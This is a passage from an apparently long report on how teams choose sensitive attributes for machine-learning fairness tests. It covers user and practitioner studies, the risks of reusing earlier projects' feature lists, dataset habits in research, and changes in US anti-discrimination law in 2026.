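Keeping race out of the inputs would not have solved the main problem in this experiment either. Harrison and colleagues had created the data with a lending rule that made no direct use of demographic attributes, yet it approved 13% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.22.

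Another Retrograde function handles this better by keeping track of earlier versions of the data, so it can usually compare the model's errors by race even after the user has deleted the race column. If the practitioners in the tutoring study had used a similar tool, they could have removed sex from the inputs and still tested for differences by sex.

### What people outside the profession choose

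The people a model makes decisions about may want a longer list of sensitive features. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) asked 30 people with no training in AI to assess a credit model built on the German Credit dataset. They analysed the answers of 26 and left out the other four, who were mainly concerned with which inputs would best measure someone's ability to repay rather than with how the model's decisions affected different groups.

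Each participant sat with a researcher for nearly two hours, using software that explained the model and its 20 features in plain language. Participants selected the features they considered crucial for assessing fairness, ranked them, and then chose how to measure fairness for each.

Participants selected between one and 11 features, with an average of 6.15. According to earlier research cited by Luo and colleagues, experts working with this dataset often choose just three: age, gender and whether the applicant is a foreign worker. Foreign-worker status can indirectly reveal a protected characteristic, such as race, though it is not one itself. The same three features came first among the participants' six most popular choices.

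| Feature | Participants who chose it (of 26) | Usual expert choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 21 | Yes |
| Foreign worker | 21 | Yes |
| Age | 20 | Yes |
| Telephone | 15 | No |
| Dependants | 12 | No |
| Purpose of the loan | 10 | No |

At least one participant chose each of the 20 features except the amount of credit. All but one participant chose both protected and unprotected features, but participants disagreed on which mattered most. Eighteen ranked gender, age or foreign-worker status first, and eight ranked another feature first. Ten changed their rankings after working through the fairness measures, including one who replaced credit history with age.

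Luo and colleagues did not give experts the same task, so their comparison is weak evidence that experts overlook half of what matters. The study compared people selecting items on a screen with habits reported in published research, where researchers may choose features partly so that their results can be compared with other people's.

Some of the participants' reasons also sound like objections to a model input. One participant called it nonsense that leaving a phone number had become another data point. That is a good reason to ask why the lender uses the column, but it doesn't necessarily mean the lender should test whether people without a phone are treated unfairly. Such a test might still be needed, for instance if most of them are poor. Luo and colleagues set aside answers that were explicitly about which inputs to use, but when people are thinking aloud, it is hard to separate objections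 to an input from concerns about a group.

Testing more features also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a model treats every group alike and a team runs one independent test per feature at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14% with three features and 26% with six. The participants were stricter than most companies would be, often tolerating deviations of only a few percentage points. None of them chose to compare groups' overall approval rates, as the impact ratio does. Many preferred to check whether an individual's result would stay the same if only one feature, such as age, were different.

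Still, the study is a reason for a team to ask outsiders before it settles its list. The participants raised dependants and the purpose of a loan, which a team working only from the law might never discuss. But they were not representative of borrowers in general. Of the 30 recruits, 27 were aged 40 or under and 29 had a university degree. They could also choose only from the dataset's own columns, so they could not choose disability or religion.

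### What practitioners report about themselves

Surveys reach more people than these sessions do, but they rely on self-reports. In *Fairness-Aware Practices from Developers' Perspective*, Voria, Sellitto and colleagues collected 155 usable responses from people who work on machine learning systems. They asked how much each of 28 practices improves fairness, how often respondents apply it and how much effort it takes. They split the practices among three questionnaires, so only about 50 people rated each practice.

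The four practices that respondents reported using most often all involved preparing data. They included balancing a dataset so that small groups have enough records, and searching the data for signs of discrimination. The practice closest to choosing sensitive features was using surveys, interviews and focus groups to find out what fairness requires. Respondents rated it as high-impact but also as one of the three most laborious practices, and it was not among the four they used most.

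These answers seem to conflict with what happened in Dong and colleagues' sessions, where none of the 12 data scientists did anything to reduce bias until something reminded them. One possible reason is that data scientists often balance datasets simply to make a model more accurate, and may count this as a fairness practice when they answer a survey about fairness. They may also do more to reduce bias in a real job than in a one-hour exercise, or they may overstate how often they do things that sound responsible. Voria and colleagues recruited respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and most respondents had no more than three years' experience in their current role.

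Respondents did not have to pick a sensitive feature, so the survey covers what people do once they have been told which group is at risk. The questionnaire illustrated each practice with COMPAS, a US system for predicting reoffending that critics have accused of racial bias. For data balancing, it gave the example of increasing the number of Black people in the dataset. Three machine learning engineers who tried out a draft suggested, among other things, stating the protected attributes explicitly, and the researchers revised the examples accordingly.

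Deng and colleagues' online survey came closer to showing who decides. Of the 27 people who answered a question about which experts they would involve in a fairness problem, 21 chose legal and regulatory experts, 20 chose experts in the business area and 14 chose experts in reputational risk. Five of 31 respondents said that their organisation had a defined process for fairness, 15 said it had none and 11 were not sure.

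Practitioners who say they would consult a lawyer may not do so. Most of the practitioners Balayn and colleagues interviewed did not describe making much effort to contact people with relevant knowledge, though some with long experience in machine learning did. Their employers often gave them no requirements about harm, and few had made clear who was responsible for it. Where there is no process, consulting a lawyer depends on whether an individual data scientist thinks of it and has time. In the earlier survey, 14 of the 24 people who answered the last question said they would look for the fastest solution to a fairness problem.

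### How far this resembles ordinary work

None of the participants in these studies were choosing features for a model that would be deployed. Those in the modelling sessions worked alone on somebody else's data, without a legal department to consult or customers who might complain. At a company, a colleague might have noticed a missing feature or remembered an earlier dispute. But company projects also have deadlines and commercial pressure, and a data scientist who thinks of a feature may be unable to get the data for it.

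Some of the studies probably make practice look better than it is because of how they found participants. Deng and colleagues selected people who had already dealt with fairness problems, and Balayn and colleagues' unpaid volunteers typically took part to learn about harms or help research. If people this interested failed to think of proxies, less interested colleagues are unlikely to do much better. The survey figures have a similar weakness. Only 21 of the 71 people who started Deng and colleagues' survey finished it, so the five in 31 with a defined process is not a reliable estimate for the industry. Even if a sample of that size were random, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 20 to one in three.

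The two studies that did not mention fairness to participants are a better guide to what data scientists do by default. In both, participants seldom examined groups without a prompt. But both studies used loan or income data with obvious demographic columns, which is an easy case. Neither shows how people would choose sensitive features for a dataset such as machine readings or delivery times, where the groups at risk are less visible.

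These studies also provide little evidence about people who work with AI assistants. The 2022 interviews took place before such assistants were widely used, and Dong and colleagues switched off all the AI features in their notebooks. A coding assistant might suggest sensitive features that a hurried data scientist would miss, or it might default to sex, race and age, as many tutorials do. None of these studies compared an assistant's list of sensitive features with a person's.

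## When can a team reuse an earlier project's choices?

Reusing an earlier project's list of sensitive features saves time. In SIFT's marketing example, Team B took over Team A's list, and Dodwell and colleagues consider the time saved important because campaigns have to reach the market quickly. Reuse also makes a company more consistent, since two hiring teams that start from the same list will at least test the same groups. A team can also learn from failures recorded in earlier projects. Dodwell and colleagues recall that Amazon abandoned a tool for identifying technical talent because it had learned to penalise women after being trained on past CVs, most of them from men. A hiring team that finds a record like this can see that sex belongs on its list without repeating the failure.

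The earlier team chose its list of sensitive features for a particular decision about particular people. The list is good evidence for a new project only if the decision, the population it affects, the jurisdiction, the law in force and the meaning of the data are all sufficiently alike. If each of these five matched 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would match only 59% of the time.

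### How text search can mislead

Suppose a telecoms company has two projects whose descriptions, without common words such as "the", look like this:

- predict existing customers likely accept new phone plan
- predict existing customers likely accept new credit card

Each has eight words, and they share six. If every word has the same weight, their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{6}{\sqrt{8}\,\sqrt{8}} = 0.75.$$

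Counting two-word phrases as well would hardly change this. The descriptions then share 11 of their 15 terms, and the similarity is 0.73.

But credit law applies to the credit card. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) compares the attributes that different laws protect. Its list for US lending includes age, religion and receipt of public assistance, none of which the credit card team would test for if it copied Team A's list of marital status, race and sex.

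Giving rare words more weight helps a little. In a telecoms company, "phone" and "plan" are common and "credit" and "card" are not. If the shared words have a weight of 1, "phone" and "plan" a weight of 0.5, and "credit" and "card" a weight of 2, the similarity falls to 0.63. But it would fall just as far for any other pair of equally rare words, whether or not they changed which law applies. In SIFT, the person who reviews the matches has to notice the legal difference.

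A search can also compare facts about the projects directly. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, describe a system that looks through past AI incidents for ones that could recur in a new product. It assigns each incident and product a value for eight features, such as the technology, the application domain and the target users. The relevance of incident $I$ to product $P$ is

$$\hat{y}(P,I) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{8} \beta_i\, m_i(P,I) + \beta_{\text{text}}\,\text{sim}_{\text{text}}(P,I) + b\Big),$$

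where $m_i$ is 1 if the two have the same value for feature $i$ and 0 otherwise, $\text{sim}_{\text{text}}$ is the similarity of their descriptions, the system learns the weights $\beta$ and the constant $b$ from examples, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The phone plan and the credit card would probably differ in application domain, which would lower the score if that feature has a positive weight.

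A language model rated the system's recommendations above those of a generic baseline in 86.2% of cases. This figure may partly reflect agreement between language models, because GPT-4o assigned the features and rated the examples used in training. However, Tang and colleagues did check a sample of the comparisons against human judgement.

The original eight features did not include jurisdiction or the vulnerable groups affected. Tang and colleagues added both, along with 11 others, after 21 people familiar with AI tried the system and suggested what was missing. Even so, a score that adds up matches is a poor test of whether to copy an earlier project's list of sensitive features. Close matches on most other points can outweigh a difference in jurisdiction, even though that difference alone may make the list wrong. It is safer to use the score to find candidate projects and then check the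 five conditions one at a time.

### Where two projects can differ

Two projects that use the same kind of model may still need different lists of sensitive features if the decisions are too different. *Identities are not Interchangeable* (Wang, 2025) criticises a popular test of language models that checks for discrimination by age, gender and race in decisions ranging from approving a loan to going on a date. We may not want a lender to consider an applicant's age or gender, but most people see nothing wrong with considering both when choosing a partner.

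Two projects may need to test the same attribute but require different criteria for passing. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, imagine a model that prioritizes older adults over younger ones for flu shots. A team that borrowed a hiring project's rule of roughly equal selection rates across ages would count this as bias, even though older people are at higher risk from flu.

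When the population changes, the most important attribute may be one that the earlier team had no reason to consider. Caste, a hereditary system of social ranks, matters a great deal in India but rarely appears on American lists of sensitive attributes. *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models with questions about short stories involving two people. Many of the stories did not contain enough information to answer the question, so the right answer was "unknown". Some versions named each person's group, while others only hinted at it, for instance by mentioning that one person had wrinkles or visited a temple.

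In models with downloadable weights, stereotyped answers to these incomplete stories were over six times as common when the story only hinted at the group as when it named the group. Bias was worst for caste and mildest for gender. Including worked examples in the prompt reduced the bias from hints by 79%, but caste bias was still four times as high as bias on any other attribute. A team that built a product for India on one of these models and copied a feature list with sex but not caste would be testing where the bias was mildest. Stereotyped answers are a good reason to test a product's decisions about real applicants, although they don't show that those decisions are unfair.

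Jurisdiction matters separately from population, because laws differ even where populations have similar problems. According to Wang, Indian law protects people from caste discrimination but has no specific safeguards for age, South Africa protects people on the basis of HIV status, and New Zealand prohibits discrimination based on political opinion. A feature list made for US hiring would miss HIV status and political opinion. Laws can also differ within a country. A US hiring team has good reason to split its data at age 40, but a different age discrimination act covers federally funded programmes and applies to other ages as well. If a federally funded training scheme reused the split at 40, its team might never notice that the scheme was turning away the youngest applicants.

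The law can also change while everything else stays the same. If a US company used the Uniform Guidelines to justify its list of sensitive features in its 2025 record, it would have had to review that list after the Department of Justice declared the guidelines unconstitutional in June 2026.

Finally, columns with the same name can mean different things in different datasets, and a column's name can misdescribe its contents. Simson and colleagues found that 10 of 22 publications using the German Credit dataset reported extracting sex or gender from it, although it lacks the information needed to do so. Most of Luo and colleagues' participants chose gender from this same dataset. Categories also change over time. Wang points out that the US census split "Asian Pacific Islander" into two categories in 1997, so "race" in older data may merge groups that newer data separates.

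How a team divides people into groups can even change which model looks fairest. Simson and colleagues looked at nine papers that used records of a Portuguese bank's telephone marketing. The papers differed in the version of the data, the attribute they treated as protected (age, job or marital status) and the way they grouped ages, which made seven set-ups. They ranked 13 models under each set-up, once by performance and once by the gap between groups in the share of actual positives the model found. The average correlation between set-ups was 0.75 for the performance rankings and 0.04 for the fairness rankings. The fairness rankings disagreed partly because a model can be fair by age and unfair by job. Rankings based on how often each group got a positive prediction, which is closer to what an impact ratio measures, were more stable. Even so, a record that a model passed a fairness test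 for age is of little use to the next team unless it also gives the age groups, the version of the data and the fairness measure.

### Omissions travel with the list

A bias history records the attributes a team tested, but not those nobody considered. A later team that copies the list will therefore leave out the same attributes without realizing it.

In SIFT's marketing example, Team B made this kind of omission by never testing for age, although age was one of the model's inputs. The appendix to Dodwell and colleagues' paper shows that the data grouped customers into seven age bands, from "17 to 25" to "over 75", so the team could have run the test without collecting more data.

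Testing for age might or might not have found a gap. Dodwell and colleagues gave age no direct effect on the simulated survey answers, but the answers did depend on income, which tends to vary with age. There may also have been a good reason to leave age out, since companies often offer discounts to students or pensioners. But Team B had no record of one, and neither would the credit card team if it copied Team B's list.

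By then a search would return two earlier projects with the same three sensitive features, although only Team A had chosen them and the other team had copied its list. The credit card team might conclude that two teams had independently made the same choice. A company can avoid this mistake by recording where each list came from and counting a list and its copies as one piece of evidence.

Developers often copy risk descriptions when documenting AI models. In *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) examined 450,000 model cards from Hugging Face, which are descriptions that developers publish with their models. Only 14% mentioned risks, and 96% of those had risk text identical to text in an initial set of 2,672 cards, an average of about 23 copies per original. Some of the copying may be harmless, because many models on the site are modified versions of others and may share their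 risks, but a reader can't tell from the copied text whether anyone checked that the same risks apply.

### Which attributes researchers study

Academic fairness researchers also tend to reuse what is already there. Simson and colleagues examined 280 experiments in 142 publications from 2014 to mid-2021, which together used 36 datasets. They compared the attributes in the datasets with those protected by human rights declarations and by US and EU law.

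None of the 36 datasets recorded religion, belief or opinion. Three recorded disability or health conditions, but no experiment used these as protected attributes. Socioeconomic attributes such as property were more often available, but researchers frequently ignored them, so missing data only partly explains which protected attributes they chose. Simson and colleagues suggest that people tend to see wealth as a matter of merit, which may discourage researchers from treating it as a basis for unfairness.

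Researchers also removed small groups from attributes they did study. COMPAS, the US dataset on reoffending, has six racial categories. Of the 69 publications that used the dataset, 59 gave enough detail for Simson and colleagues to work out how the researchers had handled those categories.

| Treatment of race in COMPAS | Publications (of 59) |
|---|---|
| Discarded the records of some groups | 38 |
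| Merged some groups | 20 |
| Kept all six categories | 1 |

Fifty-three of the 59 papers ended up with just two racial groups. Only the paper that kept all the original categories had Asian and Native American people as separate groups. A team that copied "race" from one of the other papers could not detect unfair treatment of either group.

A smaller check of papers from two 2023 conferences gave similar results. Eight of the ten previously most popular datasets were still among the most popular. A few experiments covered disability, property or sexual orientation, but none covered religion. *Bias Begins with Data*, a follow-up by Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025), collects 44 datasets for fairness research, nearly 60% of them from the United States. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) used Adult, COMPAS and a credit dataset to test for bias by sex, race and age, the three attributes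 studied most often.

Ghosh and Wilson's newer survey covers 189 papers on bias in AI systems, including language models, published over about ten years.

| Attribute | Papers that studied it (of 189) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 151 | 79.9% |
| Race or ethnicity | 57 | 30.2% |
| Age | 39 | 20.6% |
| Religion | 36 | 19.1% |
| Nationality | 25 | 13.2% |

Fifty-eight of the papers studied only gender. The most common reason researchers gave was that large datasets with gender labels already existed. This is an example of path dependence. Gender is the easiest attribute to study because earlier researchers labelled it, and this leads to more datasets and methods for gender. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025) likewise finds that most work on language models focuses on race and gender, while caste and religion remain understudied.

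Religion appears much more often in this survey than in Simson and colleagues' study, where no experiment used it. One likely reason is that a researcher can test a language model for religious bias by writing a prompt about a Muslim or a Christian, whereas a test on a table of loan applicants needs a column for religion.

This evidence is all about researchers. Simson and colleagues say they could not interview practitioners or otherwise study industry, so their counts do not measure how many companies leave out religion or merge racial groups. Companies may choose differently because they have their own data, lawyers, and customers who complain. But company teams have the same incentive to use whatever columns they already hold, and many learn fairness testing from tutorials built on the same datasets. Dodwell and colleagues, who worked at AT&T, used the Adult dataset and reduced race to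 two groups. Companies probably have similar habits, though perhaps to a different degree.

### What a reusable record contains

The failures above suggest what a later team needs to know before it copies a list. Team A's record might have looked like this:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision and people affected | Which existing US customers receive a discount on a new service |
| Jurisdiction and law | US federal law, and the law of each state served |
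| Features included, and why | Sex, race, marital status: the discounts should not go disproportionately to any of these groups |
| Features left out, and why | Age: legal staff approved age-based offers for this service. Disability: no data held |
| Data source and categories | Marketing file from an outside supplier, March version; race recorded as white or non-white |
| Origin of the list | New, not copied |
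| Reviewer and date | A named member of the legal staff, 3 March 2020 |
| Expiry | 3 March 2021 |
| Triggers for earlier review | A new product, country, customer group or data supplier; a change in the law; a complaint |

SIFT's bias history has no fields for the date, jurisdiction or reviewer, although Dodwell and colleagues want companies to be able to quickly find the people responsible for a model. SIFT deletes only abandoned projects, so Team A's record disappears after a year, while Team B's copy of the same list can stay in the database indefinitely. It would make more sense to keep both records for their lessons and let only the permission to copy the list expire.

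The reasons for an earlier project's choices matter most. Wang argues that people who choose attributes for a fairness test should state clearly why discrimination on those grounds would be harmful. A stated reason also makes it easier to see when a choice no longer applies. The credit card team could tell from the note "Age: legal staff approved age-based offers for this service" that it needed to ask again, but not from a list that simply left age out.

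Vedula and colleagues' paper is a good example of recording why a team left out a feature. They had planned to include race in their test, but dropped it because the people who checked the hints did not agree closely enough on which race each one suggested. Anyone who reuses the test can see that race is missing because of a problem with the hints and still needs its own test.

A team can't explain why it left out a sensitive feature it never considered. It can reduce this problem by working through a checklist longer than any one project's list and writing a line about each item. Simson and colleagues' seven categories would be a reasonable start: gender and sexual identity, racial and ethnic origin, socioeconomic status, religion and opinion, family, disability and health, and age. They warn that their list is incomplete and give the example of veteran status, which some countries protect.

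Software defaults need the same care. The software that accompanies Simson and colleagues' 2025 collection comes with a documented choice of sensitive attributes for each dataset, which users can change. This is clearly better than an undocumented choice. But when the software converts a dataset to its simplest form, it also groups people into a majority and a minority by default. Users who keep this setting will merge the smaller groups, much as most of the COMPAS papers did.

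### Looking outside the company

Documentation from outside can fill some of the gaps in a company's own records. A datasheet describes where a dataset came from and what its columns mean, and one for German Credit could have warned researchers, before the ten publications, that they could not recover applicants' sex. A model card is supposed to cover a model's intended uses and known risks, but Rao and colleagues found that most cards have nothing on risks. Their system, RiskRAG, drafts a risk report for a model by searching the 2,672 original cards and 649 real incidents. In a trial with 50 developers who were considering a model for use in hiring, 74% preferred its report to an ordinary model card. The trial measured developers' preferences, and they may prefer a clear, useful report even if it leaves out a group at risk.

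Public incident databases contain failures from many companies, so a team can use them to find groups that no colleague has considered. The AI Incident Database collects reports from the public, and Dodwell and colleagues suggest it as a starting point for a company's own database. RiskLens covers 2,034 incidents from a different collection, AIAAIC. However, an incident gets into these databases only if somebody notices the harm and reports it, which is less likely for groups that developers rarely test. A team can reasonably add disability to its list after finding a similar product that failed disabled users, but an empty search doesn't justify removing it.

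## What does legal and compliance review settle, and for how long?

A team drafts its list of sensitive features from earlier projects, incident databases and its own knowledge, then takes it to lawyers and to compliance staff, who check that the company follows the law and its own policies. Their approval reflects only the law on the day they give it, and in the United States the rules on unintentional discrimination changed several times during 2026.

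### What to ask the reviewers

A team will learn more from legal and compliance reviewers by asking specific questions than by asking whether the model is fair. It can ask which characteristics the applicable law protects, whether the company may use an attribute in the way the team proposes, what the company has to test, and who accepts the remaining risk.

The characteristics the law protects depend on what is being decided and where, and hardly at all on the model. A US company that used one score for credit cards, mortgages and job applications would have to check three different federal lists of protected characteristics.

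Whether the company may use an attribute depends on what it wants the attribute for. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids US lenders to discriminate on the basis of certain characteristics, and the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) allows a statistically sound scoring system to use age to predict repayment, as long as elderly applicants never lose points for their age. The score may not use any other characteristic ECOA covers, including sex. A lender that asks whether it may "use age and sex" therefore needs a separate answer for each, and further answers if it wants them only for testing.

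The law often requires less testing than people expect. Most US anti-discrimination statutes forbid certain conduct but don't prescribe a statistic. A growing number of states and cities require audits of automated hiring tools, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). However, a required audit may cover only some of the features worth testing. New York City's rules, enforced since 2023, require impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these. Like the Uniform Guidelines, they leave out age and disability.

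Somebody also has to accept the remaining risk. A lawyer can estimate how likely a claim is and how well the company could defend it, but whether to go ahead is a business decision, and the record should name the manager who made it. SIFT's marketing example doesn't make clear whether the legal and compliance staff who approved Team B's model gave advice or took responsibility.

### The protected lists compared

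The list of protected characteristics in US employment law comes from several statutes. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, as the law firm Husch Blackwell notes in *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). Separate acts cover age, disability and genetic information. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces all of these statutes.

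The list of protected characteristics in US credit law began in 1974 with only sex and marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance, and the good-faith use of one's rights under consumer credit law. The Fair Housing Act has its own list, which applies to home loans as well as sales and rentals.

| Attribute | US employment | US credit | US housing | UK Equality Act | EU directives |
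|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sex | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Religion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Employment only |
| Age | From 40 | If old enough to sign a contract | No | Yes | Employment only |
| Disability | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Employment only |
| Sexual orientation | As part of sex | Not named | Not named | Yes | Employment only |
| Marital status | No | Yes | No | Married people and civil partners, at work | No |
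| Children in the household | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Income from public assistance | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Genetic information | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The law may protect a characteristic in some settings but not others. UK law, for instance, protects people from age discrimination at work and in most services, but not when a landlord lets a flat. EU rules on race and sex extend to goods and services, while the directive on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation covers only employment. Member states often go further, so an EU lender has to check national law too. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights covers many more characteristics, including language, property and political opinion, but it mainly binds EU institutions, and national governments when they apply EU law.

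Even a single product can fall under two lists. A US mortgage lender has to combine the nine characteristics protected by ECOA with the seven protected by the Fair Housing Act. Five appear on both lists, so the combined list has 11. ECOA's list omits disability and families with children, while the Fair Housing Act's omits marital status, age, public assistance and the use of consumer credit rights.

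Some gaps in legal coverage are narrower than they look. ECOA does not mention disability, but it gives some protection to disabled applicants who live on public disability benefits, because of the source of their income, though not to those who live on a salary. A team working from a table like the one above would probably miss this, but a reviewer who knows both the statute and the applicants can point it out.

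### What a sign-off leaves open

Reviewers mostly judge whether the company could defend a decision. Suppose a personal-loan model turns down 30% of creditworthy disabled applicants and 10% of other creditworthy applicants. The model wrongly rejects disabled applicants at three times the rate of others, but a reviewer has little reason to object under ECOA, which doesn't include disability among its protected characteristics. State law may protect disabled applicants in one state and not in another, even though the model behaves identically in both.

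Reviewers also see only what the team sends them. In SIFT's example, Team B had not tested age, so the reviewers' approval is no evidence about fairness by age. A good reviewer would have asked about it. But if the team presents its list of sensitive features as settled and asks only whether the ratios are acceptable, reviewers can easily answer only that question.

Finally, a sign-off covers only a specific use of specific data. For example, a personal-loan model might use the number of dependants as an input. Federal credit law does not protect families with children as such, so a reviewer might approve the input after checking that the lender uses it in the same way for men and women and for married and single people. The Fair Housing Act, which applies to mortgages, does protect those families. If the lender later uses the model for mortgages, the earlier approval doesn't cover that use,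 even if the code hasn't changed.

### Why a company might prefer not to measure

When a team measures a disparity, it creates a document. In a US lawsuit, the other side can usually demand relevant documents, and this one might help a rejected applicant prove a claim. Lawyers therefore sometimes advise companies to test only under legal privilege, or not to test at all.

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get legal advice. If a company's lawyer asks for an analysis of hiring rates to advise on the risk of a lawsuit, the company can usually refuse to hand over both her advice and the analysis. The National Law Review article recommends this approach because an opponent could otherwise obtain the company's candid self-assessment. That risk is real, although the article is a law firm's advice to employers, and law firms earn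 fees from directing such analyses.

Privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, however. The company may keep its lawyer's memo secret, but it will normally have to produce the application records and the model's decisions, from which an opposing expert can calculate the same impact ratio. If the company relies on its tests to show a court how careful it was, it will also generally lose the privilege over those tests.

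This is hard to combine with a shared bias history like SIFT's, because the more widely a company circulates an analysis, the harder it is to argue that the analysis was a confidential request for legal advice. One compromise is to keep the list of sensitive features, the reasons for it and the test methods in the shared record, and to keep counsel's assessment of legal exposure in a separate file. It is harder to decide where to keep the measured ratios, since later teams need the same figures that litigants want.

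US credit law has a rule that was meant to ease this problem. Regulation B protects the results of a lender's self-test from regulators and applicants who allege a violation of ECOA, and the CFPB kept this protection in 2026. To keep the protection, the lender must take corrective action if the test shows that a violation probably occurred. The test must also create new information, for instance by sending trained testers to apply for loans. A statistical analysis of existing loan files does not qualify. Most of the tests in this report use existing records, so the protection would seldom cover them.

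The opposing view is that testing lowers a company's legal risk, because a company can repair a problem only if it finds it, ideally before anyone sues. A simple model shows when this is right. Suppose a model has an unjustified disparity. Let $s_0$ be the chance of a successful claim if the company leaves the model alone, $s_1$ the smaller chance after a repair, $L$ the loss from a successful claim and $r$ the cost of the repair. Ignoring the cost of the test, finding and repairing the problem saves money if

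$$r < (s_0 - s_1)\,L.$$

With $L$ at $10 million, $s_0$ at 5% and $s_1$ at 1%, any repair that costs less than $400,000 is worth making. A company that tests and then does nothing is worse off than one that never tested, because the risk remains and the evidence against it is stronger. A company's reluctance to measure is therefore some evidence that it doesn't expect to act on the result.

Whether a repair saves the company money also depends on enforcement. If federal agencies stop bringing claims and $s_0$ falls to 3%, only repairs that cost less than $200,000 save money. A $300,000 repair would have saved money before but no longer does, although the harm to applicants is the same. These figures are invented, but they show how a change in enforcement policy could reduce testing without anybody forbidding it.

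Acting on a fairness test result also carries a legal risk. In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters promotion exams, saw that white candidates had done much better than Black candidates, and threw out the results. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the US Supreme Court held that this was racial discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the exams would have made it liable for disparate impact. Teams take less legal risk by testing a model before using it to make decisions, and looking for a better one, than by changing decisions about known people.

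Knowing about a disparity does not by itself prove intent. In a 1979 case about hiring preferences for military veterans, most of whom were men, the Supreme Court held that a discriminatory purpose means acting at least partly because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. A record of the disparity, the business reason for the model and the alternatives the team tried can therefore help the defence. The National Law Review article likewise tells employers to keep their validation records, which they may need to show that a selection procedure relates to the job.

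Officials disagree about whether companies should hold such data at all. In NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026), the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, argues that only a company's lawyers and human resources staff should know its employees' race and sex, because companies have used the figures to favour some groups in hiring and promotion. Kalpana Kotagal, the commission's only Democrat, replies, "Erasing data won't erase discrimination. It will make it harder to prove." Lucas's objection is strongest when the people who see the data also make decisions about individuals. A company can address much of it by letting a small testing team, but not hiring managers, see the sensitive columns.

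### Credit: the effects test goes

Disparate impact entered US law through Griggs v. Duke Power (1971). The company had required a high school diploma and test scores for certain jobs, which excluded far more Black workers than white ones. The Supreme Court held that Title VII forbade such requirements, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate, unless they were related to the job. When Congress extended ECOA in 1976, a Senate report stated that courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices", and cited Griggs. Regulation B then adopted this "effects test" for credit.

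On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a rule that removed the effects test from Regulation B, effective from 21 July. The regulation now states that ECOA does not provide for the test. A neutral criterion is still unlawful if it works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis. For example, the CFPB no longer regards it as a violation of ECOA for a lender to use postcodes because they predict repayment, even if this excludes many Black applicants, but it still regards choosing postcodes in order to exclude them as a violation.

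The CFPB's main argument is that ECOA lacks the kind of phrase about consequences that the Supreme Court has usually pointed to when recognising disparate impact. Title VII and the federal law on age discrimination forbid practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a person's status as an employee, and the Fair Housing Act forbids actions that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. ECOA only forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" the listed characteristics. The CFPB also worries that fear of liability leads lenders to consider race and sex when designing policies, and discourages cheaper or more innovative ones.

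Critics answer that Congress copied "on the basis of" from the language of Griggs a few years after the decision, and knew what it meant. A 2015 Supreme Court decision also supports them. It held that the part of the Fair Housing Act covering home loans allows disparate-impact claims, even though that part has no phrase about consequences either. The CFPB replies that the Court barely explained this holding, and that ECOA, unlike the housing act, has no neighbouring provision with such a phrase. That distinction is reasonable, but it relies on a guess about the Court's reasons. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims.

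Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. Many commenters argued that disparate impact matters more as lenders adopt artificial intelligence, because a model may learn patterns that nobody intended. Supporters replied that lenders already want to lend to every creditworthy customer, so they have reason to drop policies that prevent it. Some supporters still asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders could keep estimating the demographic make-up of their applicant pools, since other laws would still require them to consider effects. The amendments do not forbid such analysis.

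Opponents could challenge the rule in court on two grounds they have already raised with the CFPB. They said that a 30-day comment period over Thanksgiving was too short, and that the agency had not properly explained why it was abandoning a position some fifty years old. The CFPB rejected both objections, and it wrote the rule so that if a court strikes down one part, the rest stays in force. Courts will also decide for themselves what ECOA means, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

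### Employment: an opinion and an unfinished repeal

Employment law has changed less than the headlines suggested. On 9 June the Justice Department announced an opinion from its Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch. The office concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to discriminate by race, and that large differences between groups should count only as evidence of hidden intent. The opinion concentrates on race, but the same rules also apply to religion, as the legal blog Religion Clause notes in *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026).

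The office would also make it much harder to challenge a selection test. According to Husch Blackwell, the office argues that selection procedures are presumed to be job-related, and that only those with "no plausible job-relatedness" can create disparate-impact liability. Almost any commercial screening model could avoid liability under that standard, since its developers can usually give a plausible reason why each input matters.

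A group of former EEOC leaders published a rebuttal on 1 July. They point out that since 1964 Title VII has also forbidden practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, wording that concerns effects. They also object that the office relies on a concurring opinion in Ricci v. DeStefano that only Justice Antonin Scalia signed, and ignores how the majority reconciled the two kinds of discrimination. In their view, disparate impact gives employers one of their few legal reasons to check whether automated hiring systems create unjustified barriers.

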